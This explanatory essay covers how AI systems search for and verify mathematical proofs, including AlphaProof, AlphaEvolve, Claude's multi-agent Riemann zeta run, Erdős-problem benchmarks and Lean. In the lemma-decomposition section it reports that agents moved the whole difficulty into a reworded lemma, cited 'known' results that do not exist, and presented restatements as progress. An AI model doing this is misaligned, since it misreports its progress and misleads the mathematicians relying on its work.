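A system's action space is the set of moves open to it. In Lean, Euclid's choice is `minFac (n! + 1)`, which takes seven symbols if we count each bracket and treat `minFac` as one. A vocabulary of only 20 symbols would give 20⁷ = 1.28 billion strings of that length, most of them meaningless. Lean's vocabulary is far larger, and its expressions can be any length. A tree search like Deep Blue's begins by listing the legal moves, so here it couldn't get past the first step. Once somebody supplies the right number, the rest of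 the proof is routine.

Geometry has the same difficulty in a milder form. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A common proof adds the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The point D was not in the problem, and Ju and Dong explain that a program which only draws consequences from the given facts can't introduce such a point. AlphaGeometry, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, therefore alternated between a symbolic program, which derived everything it could from the diagram, and a language model, which proposed an extra point, until it reached the conclusion.

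In a field as narrow as olympiad geometry, however, a list of moves can be enough. Ju and Dong also describe HAGeo, which adds midpoints, intersections and reflections by fixed rules and reached gold-medal level without a neural network to suggest the points. Some research problems also come with a short list of moves. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture is that certain descriptions of a trivial group can always be reduced to the simplest one using a few permitted kinds of operation. A reinforcement learning system found two reductions that classical search methods had missed. So the action space is unlimited in most mathematics, but not all.

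### Difficulty, reward and stopping

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Sutskever and colleagues (2023) named two obstacles to applying board-game methods to formal proof. The action space is infinite, and there is no direct form of self-play, because a prover faces a set of statements instead of an opponent. When a statement is too hard, nothing in the set-up supplies an easier one to practise on. They found that a collection of statements of varied difficulty could partly make up for the lack of self-play, since a system could start with the easy ones and work up.

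In both chess and proof search, the reward arrives only at the end. But every game of chess has a result, and AlphaZero learns as much from a loss as from a win. A failed search for a proof usually shows only that this search failed. The statement may be false, or the proof may have been one step away. Ju and Dong list sparse rewards and long sequences of steps among the main difficulties in applying reinforcement learning to mathematics.

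The difficulty is smaller when the goal is to find an object and some candidates are better than others. One example is finding how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size in 11-dimensional space. An arrangement with one more ball is a better answer, so a program can improve its answer gradually. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, improved on the best known arrangement. Partial progress on a proof is harder to score in this way, because a proof that is nine-tenths complete may be worth nothing.

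A failed attempt at a proof may also be very valuable for a different result it produces. When Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, Anthropic reported that the attempt had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A mathematician can present such a by-product as an achievement if somebody notices its value, whereas a chess player who misses checkmate can't offer another achievement in its place.

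Proof search also has no guaranteed end. One of the sample games between AlphaZero and Stockfish lasted 117 moves, which is long for chess. Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines long, and nobody could have known that length in advance. A program that checked every possible proof in order of length would eventually find one if it existed, though perhaps not within the lifetime of the universe. If none existed, the program would run forever, and an observer watching it run could not tell whether a proof was still to come. Searching for a disproof at the same time helps only if there is one. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

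Every ordinary game of chess starts from the same position, whereas somebody has to choose a statement before a search for a proof can begin. This was a practical problem for AlphaZero's successors, because a system that learns from experience needs millions of statements to prove.

### How AlphaProof adapted the method

Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by keeping AlphaZero's loop and replacing the parts that depended on a board game. Lean takes the place of the board. A position is Lean's display of the current assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic, a short command that runs a small program to transform those goals. AlphaProof writes its tactics as text, so it can introduce any object that Lean can express. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's step, `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof of 12 tactics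 in a row scores −12 and shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts towards the score, much as a chess move is judged by the strongest reply to it.

AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion adjustable numbers. It outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain, which correspond to AlphaZero's p and v. Because the action space is infinite, AlphaProof samples a limited number of tactics from the network, and Lean discards the invalid ones. If the search keeps returning to a promising position, AlphaProof samples more tactics there. AlphaZero can consider every legal move, however unlikely, but if AlphaProof's network gives the decisive step almost no probability, the search will almost certainly never try it.

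For the same reason, AlphaProof couldn't start from random numbers as AlphaZero did when it learned chess without seeing a human game. Random text is hardly ever a valid tactic, let alone a proof. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematical writing, then on some 300,000 examples of tactics from proofs people had written for Mathlib.

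AlphaProof's starting positions were formal statements produced by autoformalization. Hubert and colleagues took about a million problems in ordinary language and had a language model translate each into Lean many times, producing around 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong. In one test on 50 olympiad problems, the final version of the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. The errors mattered less for training than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

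A scheduling program then chose which statements to attempt. It favoured new ones and those that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts. It gave lower priority to statements that AlphaProof had mastered or had never solved. Problems at the edge of a system's ability serve the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in self-play. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

For the hardest problems, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then trained further on these variants and the target itself. For Euclid's theorem, the variants might include the claim that there is a prime above 100, or the claim that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, which is a step in the full proof.

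Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems, excluding geometry, from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem, and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variants, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised the figure to 58.3%. The final success rate was 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

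### The 2024 olympiad and what followed

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved, far longer than contestants have, and it failed on both combinatorics problems.

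Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and after a day they still had not managed to translate one of the combinatorics problems. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". For these, another language model produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem, but only 7% for the sixth.

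Unlike competition problems, research problems may have no known solution. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) traces the next steps from AlphaProof to AlphaEvolve's new constructions and then to Aletheia's work on Erdős problems. Aletheia also solved several questions from First Proof, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians had taken from their own research. It uses a language model to check its arguments, so it lacks Lean's guarantee of correctness but can work without a formal version of every definition. The counterexamples and proofs of 2026 also came from general language models, which can choose their own methods.

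### Was the Riemann proof brute force?

After Alpöge released his proof, the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that Claude's approach resembled the one Deep Blue used against Kasparov. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador pictures all the arguments one could build from the axioms as an enormous tree. Every theorem is somewhere in the tree, and the difficulty is finding a path to it. He argues that in mathematics this means searching many fields at once as well as following long chains of steps, and that only an AI that has learned from the literature of all those fields can do so.

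He tested part of this idea by measuring how widely a finished proof draws on mathematics. He sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each file of a Lean proof to a field by its name and the names of the results inside. His first measure is the effective number of fields. A proof whose steps are spread evenly over four fields scores 4, while one that mentions four fields but stays mostly in one scores less. His second measure is the proportion of links that connect different fields, where a link means one step uses another.

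Zador compared five proofs. Two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, came from work with AI. People had found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof had the most fields (12) and the largest share of links between different fields (29%). Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he produced the map automatically from text and Lean code. He also assigned the steps for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the rest.

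Even if the figures are right, they describe the proof, and we can infer little from them about the search. Someone could find a proof that spans 12 fields through one good analogy, or try billions of dead ends before finding a narrow one. To show that Claude used brute force, we would need to know how many approaches it tried and how it chose them, which Alpöge has not made public. Mint's report that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages is poor evidence of a very large search, because International Business Times reports that Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure.

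From what we know of it, the search was not much like Deep Blue's. It started from Alpöge's analogy with Stepanov's method, and nobody could have picked the length of Claude's chain of theta lifts from a list of legal moves. Deep Blue also judged each position by a fairly crude formula, whereas a language model uses a great deal of learned judgement in every step it proposes. AlphaZero is a closer comparison, and it beat a program of Deep Blue's type with a far smaller search.

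Zador's figures may even fit a different explanation better. He recalls that in March Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. If the second guess was right, we would expect a high proportion of links between fields. The measure can't show whether it was right either, because it doesn't separate new connections from old ones.

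The comparison has some merit when it comes to computing power. No human team could follow as many lines of attack in a week as OpenAI's thousands of agents did before they found the Navier–Stokes blow-up. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that result and quoted a mathematician who also mentioned Deep Blue and Kasparov. Comparing the two events as historic defeats for human experts is easier to defend than Zador's claim about method.

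### What changes once the statement is fixed

Much of the contrast with chess disappears once someone has chosen a statement and written it in Lean, provided Mathlib has all the definitions it needs. The rules are then exact, and the result is as clear as checkmate. Proof is easier than chess in one respect, because AlphaProof can keep a single search tree for the whole attempt and return to any branch, while AlphaZero has to commit to a move and play on from its opponent's reply. The lack of an opponent also matters less, since a good supply of problems and variants can take its place.

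Learned judgement makes the infinite action space and the possibility of an endless search more manageable, but it removes neither. A formal statement of Euclid's theorem doesn't suggest using n! + 1 in the proof, and a proof assistant can't measure how close an unfinished argument is to success. Extra computing power is therefore more reliably useful in chess, where a program can always play some move and more time usually improves its choice.

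Stating a problem formally can be a large task. In 2024 the Mathlib library lacked so much of the geometry used in olympiads that Hubert and colleagues found it impractical even to state many geometry problems in it, and they left geometry to a separate system. Unlike a chess program, which never has to invent a new piece, a mathematician may need a concept that no library contains. Hubert and colleagues regard this as the particularly hard part of moving from competitions to research, because a system would have to keep adding concepts to the library as well as solve problems with existing ones.

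## What does it take to find a proof that nobody has found?

To find a new proof, a system has to propose a step that nobody has tried and recognise when a proposed step is wrong. The systems of 2026 also recall results from distant fields, break problems into lemmas, compute examples, abandon approaches that fail, keep records over days of work, and divide the work among many agents. A successful run often involves most of these abilities, so it is hard to tell which ones were necessary. Giving the same problems to a simpler agent or a different model helps to answer this. The few such comparisons suggest that the language model matters more than the organisation around it.

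### Search over programs

In some systems, a language model proposes candidates and an ordinary program rejects the ones that fail. FunSearch, an early Google DeepMind system, looked for cap sets this way. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line, where lines continue from 2 back round to 0. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many to check every collection.

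FunSearch prompted its language model to write a short piece of code that gives each point a priority, rather than to list the points directly. A fixed program then went through the points from highest to lowest priority, adding each one that did not complete a line, and the size of the finished set was the code's score. FunSearch kept the best pieces of code, showed some of them to the model, prompted it for an improved version, and repeated this many times. Most suggestions could be useless, because a bad one wasted only the time it took to run. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts the resulting cap sets, which beat the best known bounds, among the first results that language models produced on open problems.

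AlphaEvolve uses the same loop but can rewrite much longer programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, but a program could score every answer to these problems, which it can't do for an unfinished proof.

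### 650 failed ideas and a second attempt

Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis raised the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The attempt is unusually well documented, because Anthropic released a paper, a formal proof and long records of the search. Claude wrote the main account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, from its own logs, and no person edited it. This summary is weaker evidence than the logs, but Anthropic also published detailed transcripts of the crucial runs.

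*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. In the first session Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. About a thousand short-lived agents proposed and attacked ideas in that session, and they left a list of 106 ideas that had passed their tests.

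The second session began about ten days later, with one copy of Claude as coordinator. It read the list and found that every idea was a reworded known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a numerical check that merely agreed with the hypothesis, or nearly a tautology. After that, it used the list only as a record of what not to repeat.

The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote briefs for 60 subagents, of which 58 ran. Each subagent was a separate copy of Claude that saw only its brief and the files the coordinator told it to read. Most briefs required a test on a case where the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. An argument that works just as well for this function cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the test exposes many bad ideas early.

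The first eleven attempts failed, and so did six more a few hours later. Each reached a dead end, ran into a known limit, or reduced the hypothesis to something at least as hard. Another subagent tried to build an object whose existence would settle the question, but a quantity that had to stay positive kept turning negative. The coordinator did nothing with this finding for twelve hours. Then Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", and the coordinator proposed using the negative values to count zeros off the line.

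The record suggests that Claude spent most of a day working on the hypothesis, and that the new question came out of a failed attempt. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported instead that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar-sounding question.

### How one half of the zeros came within reach

The proposal relies on a formula by André Weil that turns certain sums over the zeros into sums over the primes. The formula makes it possible to build a large symmetric matrix (a square table of numbers) for the zeros in a given range of heights, using only the primes. Such a matrix stretches space by a fixed factor in each of several perpendicular directions, and these factors are its eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is negative, the matrix also reverses the corresponding direction.

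Each distinct zero on the critical line adds at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side at the same height, and each pair adds at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The coordinator therefore asked a subagent, E2, to bound the number of pairs off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues.

According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, E2 decided within an hour that this would fail. The correctly defined matrix had no negative eigenvalues in any range E2 could compute. That proves little, because some pairs off the line may add no negative eigenvalue to a matrix of limited size. About two hours and twenty minutes after it started, E2 turned to the positive eigenvalues.

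Suppose there are N zeros in the range. Let s be the number of distinct zeros on the line, p the number of pairs off it, and k the number of positive eigenvalues. Then

k ≤ s + p and N ≥ s + 2p, so s ≥ 2k − N

The primes provide a lower limit on k. They show that the eigenvalues add up to about N and that their squares add up to about 4N/3. If only a few eigenvalues were positive, those few would have to be very large for the total to reach N, and then their squares would add up to too much. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this exact, and gives k ≥ N² ÷ (4N/3) = 3N/4. It follows that

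s ≥ 2 × 3N/4 − N = N/2

At least half of the zeros are on the line, apart from an error that becomes negligible at great heights. The previous record was 5/12, or about 41.7%.

E2 then tested the prediction that k is at least about 0.75N. Using only primes, it calculated lower limits of 0.766N, 0.762N and 0.757N at increasing heights, which are consistent with the prediction. It also ranked the ways the argument might be wrong, and put "Too strong to be new" at the top.

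The coordinator was doubtful too, and told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong". It gave different parts of the argument to three more copies of Claude to referee, and told them to find an error and not to read each other's reports. One referee planted hundreds of artificial zeros off the line to see if the method would wrongly count them as on it, and it never did. The referees found one real gap, and one of them proposed a repair that another subagent later made rigorous.

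### From one half to two thirds

Sumner next wrote "Push it to ⅔", and the coordinator assigned two subagents to the task. One looked for better test functions to put into Weil's formula, but only improved 0.5 to 0.5066. The other, E2-pairs, worked from an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973.

Montgomery had assumed the Riemann hypothesis and shown that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they occur only once. A zero that occurs m times counts m times towards N and contributes m² to a sum of squares, which is about 4N/3 as before. For a simple zero, m² = 2m − 1. For any other zero, m is at least 2, so m² ≥ 2m. Adding these up over all the zeros gives

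4N/3 ≥ 2N − (number of simple zeros)

and the number of simple zeros is at least 2N/3.

Eigenvalues don't have to be whole numbers, so the coordinator warned in its brief that this step could not be used, and recommended a different one. The coordinator also noted that x² ≥ 2x − 1 for every real number x, because (x − 1)² can't be negative. But it dismissed this inequality because applying it to all the positive eigenvalues together gives only k ≥ 2N/3, which is worse than the 3N/4 already known. E2-pairs spent an hour on numerical experiments that contradicted the brief. It then applied the dismissed inequality to the contribution of the zeros on the line alone, using an inequality of John von Neumann's to separate that contribution from the rest. The resulting bound, 2N/3, applies directly to the number of zeros on the line, so it avoids the doubling and subtraction that had reduced three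 quarters to one half.

An infrastructure fault stopped the subagent E2-pairs four minutes after it had saved a five-line proof of its inequality. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted E2-pairs, which took eleven minutes to derive the result about the zeros. A better test function then raised the proportion from two thirds to 0.6725, which is Anthropic's 67.2%. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, later strengthened the theorem to show that this proportion of the zeros are simple as well as on the critical line.

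The method cannot be extended to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the properties it uses also hold for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, for which the corresponding hypothesis is false.

### Who did what in the zeta run

Claude's account sorts the 60 subagents by what they turned out to contribute:

| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Supplied the two key ideas | 2 |
| Tried other routes, which failed or went unused | 30 |
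| Helped with the paper but not its central proof | 6 |
| Produced other results or research tools | 7 |
| Checked arguments | 13 |
| Reviewed the literature | 1 |
| Wrote the paper | 1 |

Anthropic's post groups the six and the seven together and says all thirteen contributed ideas to the two successful subagents. In the longer account, most of them had a smaller role. Claude produced 31 million tokens of output over the two sessions. In the second session, the subagents ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved the result.

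Sumner's messages also gave more direction than the post implies when it describes them as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". According to the longer account, he suggested the starting points for three of the opening attempts (all of which failed), asked for new directions just before the breakthrough, and set the target of two thirds. He supplied none of the mathematics in the proof, but without his prompts the coordinator might well have stopped, since it had told him early on that nothing on its list was a partial proof.

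Most of the mathematical ingredients were already in print. Enrico Bombieri had observed in 2000 that negative eigenvalues count pairs off the line. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had shown that Montgomery's calculation with primes works without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Goldston and Suriajaya had identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if someone removed it. E2 never went online and recalled the four-author theorem from memory, with some hesitation. Claude writes in its paper that it knows of no earlier work that combined these eigenvalue counts with the sum of squares.

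Recall across fields was therefore an important part of this discovery, but it was not enough. Specialists knew the prime-number calculation better than E2 did, but they had used it to add up positive terms one at a time. E2 treated all the zeros together as one matrix and counted its eigenvalues.

The two successful subagents also departed from their briefs. E2 abandoned the negative eigenvalues it had been told to count, and E2-pairs rejected the coordinator's forecast after testing it on examples. Computing examples therefore changed the direction of E2-pairs's search, rather than only confirming finished ideas.

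### Keeping records of a long search

In the zeta run, agents that could not see each other shared work through saved files. E2 started from another subagent's report of failure, and E2-pairs could resume because its proof was on disk. A record of failures is also useful to people. For the Kourovka Notebook problem, Marc Lackenby repaired an argument that the system's own reviewer had rejected.

Google DeepMind designed the system Lackenby used, *AI co-mathematician*, around such a record. It is a shared workspace where agents keep working while the mathematician does something else. The workspace saves the state of the project, tracks uncertain claims and failed hypotheses, and helps the user make the question more precise. Agents can search the literature, run computations, attempt proofs or help develop a theory. In May 2026 the system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard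 problems, which was the highest score at the time. The score doesn't show how much the workspace added to what its language model could do alone.

Good records matter most when a proof has many parts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested a system that turns research papers into formal proofs. The system breaks each paper into a plan of separate lemmas and works through them until all are proved. It proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. This is evidence that organisation matters for long proofs, although the two systems differ in other ways and the papers already contained the arguments.

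### Breaking a problem into lemmas

A Lean proof can contain gaps marked with the word `sorry`, and Lean checks the rest as if the missing pieces were there. A system can therefore state several lemmas without proofs, confirm that together they imply the theorem, and then try to prove each one separately.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Erdős problem 125. The problem involves two lists of numbers, those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...) and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The problem is whether the sums of one number from each list make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large enough N. The agent proved that they don't, because the share gets arbitrarily close to zero for some values of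 N.

The agent began with a plan of four lemmas and passed them to AlphaProof, the olympiad system. AlphaProof proved three but not the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The language model then split that lemma into pieces. One states that some powers of 3 come very close to powers of 4, and another states that the sums leave a gap near such a pair.

For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. No number on the base-3 list is between 122 and 242, and none on the base-4 list is between 86 and 255. If both numbers in a sum are below these gaps, the sum is at most 121 + 85 = 206. Otherwise it is at least 243. So no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The full proof uses near-matches like 243 and 256 at larger and larger scales to thin out the sums. After several more revisions, AlphaProof filled all the remaining gaps in the proof in under three minutes.

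The decomposition worked because the new lemmas were easier than the old one. In the best sketches from a sample of failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that only slightly reworded the problem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other attempts it relied on "known" results that did not exist. Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem, but this doesn't show that the lemmas are true or easier to prove. Even so, The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems for a few hundred* reports that mathematicians learned from failed attempts, because the formal sketch showed exactly which parts were missing.

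### A basic agent against a full one

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents from the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic agent runs several copies of the model separately. Each copy edits a proof sketch, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If the sketch still has gaps at the end of a session, or "episode", the copy adds a note on what it has learned and starts the next episode from there.

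The full agent adds two things. It can send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and its copies share a collection of sketches, much as AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. The two intermediate agents each have one of these additions. Since an unfinished proof has no score, other language models compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons are used to give each sketch an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players, and the agent uses the ratings to choose which sketches to develop.

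The full agent attempted 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, using up to 3,000 episodes for each. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their properties, and proved 44. A language model had translated these conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence.

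Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved Erdős problems to the simpler agents. The basic agent solved all nine, although it cost more on the harder ones, so these problems required neither AlphaProof nor the shared collection. But because the comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved the same nine if it had been given all 353, or solved others that the full agent missed.

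The difference in cost is also uncertain. *h1* (2026), a later study that reran some of the same problems, notes that the published figures for the full agent leave out the cost of running AlphaProof. The figures also average only over successful runs, so they don't show the expected cost of getting a proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one reads the word "density". For the other two, the agent proved only some of the parts or a variant, and the main problems remain open. Thomas Bloom runs the website that lists the problems.

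### What the failure rates show

Aletheia surveyed 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it solved four autonomously. Some sources give a larger figure, 13 out of 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers that Aletheia found in the literature and the 700 may include other problems that somebody had already solved.

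Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom wanted a fairer test. Bloom selected 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, before any AI had solved them. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

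| Problems | System | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements in Lean | Full agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OEIS conjectures | Full agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Erdős problems listed as open | Aletheia, without human help | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ so much. Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some have easy solutions that nobody had looked for. Bloom chose his 68 to avoid such cases. By contrast, mathematicians had already found short proofs for all ten problems in the second round of First Proof. Four AI systems attempted them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

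The same caution applies to the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, a number that was missing from accounts of the release. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of results, or roughly one family for every eleven problems attempted. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time, and nobody chose the 4,000 problems as a fair sample of mathematics.

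Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of Astra's failures on the other 66 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with varied settings and larger budgets. Astra solved its two benchmark conjectures every time, in six out of six attempts and four out of four, and solved three more at least once, but 172 attempts on 56 of the others solved none of them. If success were mostly luck, we would expect it to be spread more evenly. Most of these conjectures seem to be beyond this model at these budgets, and a few are comfortably within its reach.

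More money did help in some cases. One of the three extra results disproved a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is never less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Its cheaper disproof cost $405.

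That disproof came during the benchmark run because the software calculated Astra's costs at another model's lower prices and let it spend almost twice the intended amount. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left the disproof out of the score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and raised the total from two conjectures to five.

A model can also fail these tests for reasons other than lacking the right idea. It may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. The low success rates are therefore good evidence that current systems can't reliably settle a well-chosen open problem on demand, but weaker evidence about how often they have the right mathematical idea.

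### Which abilities are necessary?

The FrontierMath Erdős test gave five models the same tools, problems and nominal budget, and only Astra succeeded. With two successes out of 68, this could have been chance, but Astra's ten successes in ten attempts on those two conjectures make a real difference in ability more likely. Something in the model itself seems to matter, but the test cannot separate possible causes such as its stock of ideas, its judgement about which to pursue, and its skill in writing Lean.

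*OEIS Open* (2026) varied the tools instead, using the same 492 conjectures as Tsoukalas and colleagues. Its basic agent had a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its accuracy did not change when they added tools for delegating work to subagents, storing memories and keeping a to-do list, or when they added an offline library of mathematical papers (476,000 in their own version). Together with the basic agent's success on all nine Erdős problems, this is the best evidence that teams and elaborate memory often accompany success without being necessary for it.

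Recall may still be necessary. A language model has already learned from much of published mathematics, so a library adds only what the model didn't retain or wasn't trained on. None of these comparisons involved a model that reasons well but has little mathematical knowledge. The OEIS conjectures may also be too short to need teamwork or long records, which would be more useful in a search that lasts for days.

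None of the comparisons removed checking either, since Lean checked every draft, even for the basic agents. There is a strong case that some kind of check is necessary, because the same models invented lemmas and restated problems as if that were progress. The check doesn't have to be formal, since Aletheia and the zeta run's referees worked in ordinary language, but it has to catch most errors before other steps depend on them.

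The importance of breaking problems into lemmas is harder to judge, because every agent that wrote formal proofs could do it. A long proof probably requires it. But the decisive inequality in the zeta run took five lines, and the hard part was thinking of it.

The case for division of labour rests mainly on the zeta run. Thirty of the 60 subagents tried routes that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which two would succeed. Running many at once saved time, but a single agent might have tried the same routes one after another. The first session used about a thousand agents and found nothing that the final proof used. In the second, fewer agents worked for longer and could build on each other's reports, but they also had different briefs and more encouragement, so we can't attribute the session's success to any one of these changes. A fair test would give a single agent the same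 problem and the same 31 million tokens, but it would need a model that has not learned from the published proof.

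## How is a machine's proof checked, and can people learn from it?

AI systems deliver proofs as ordinary mathematical prose, as code for a proof assistant, or as both. Prose is easier to learn from than code but harder to trust. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as code, so within a day mathematicians could be confident it was correct, but hardly anyone could explain how it worked.

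### Why a fluent proof can be wrong

Here is a short "proof" that 2 = 1. Let a and b be equal numbers other than 0. Then

a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b

a + b = b

Since a = b, the last line means that 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1. Each line looks like routine algebra, but the step to the last line is invalid because it divides both sides by a − b, which is zero.

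This error is easy to spot because its conclusion is absurd. In a research paper the conclusion is usually plausible, and a bad step may depend on a condition from forty pages earlier. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warns that AI can write convincing arguments with subtle gaps, invalid steps or incorrect references. He attributes this partly to how language models generate text, piece by piece. Neighbouring sentences fit together well, but the process doesn't guarantee that a long argument is valid as a whole.

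Mathematicians have the same trouble with their own long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves "99% sure". Hales wasn't satisfied, and led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check it by computer. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes had some problems at first, and Kakaes reports that the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages.

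### What Lean checks

In Lean, Euclid's theorem takes two lines:

```
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

Read aloud, this is "For every natural number n, there is a p such that n is at most p and p is prime." The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (which start at 0 in Lean), ∃ means "there is", and ∧ means "and". The first line names the theorem and introduces n, the second is the claim, and a proof has to follow.

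The proof must supply a number p, a proof that n ≤ p, and a proof that p is prime. One p that works is the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, a variant of Euclid's own choice. The rest of the proof uses earlier theorems. In Lean, a theorem works like a function in a computer program. It takes proofs of its assumptions and returns a proof of its conclusion. For example, one theorem in Mathlib takes proofs that m > 0 and that m ≤ n, and returns a proof that m divides n!. This link between proofs and programs is called the Curry–Howard correspondence, and *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express describes it as the foundation of proof assistants.

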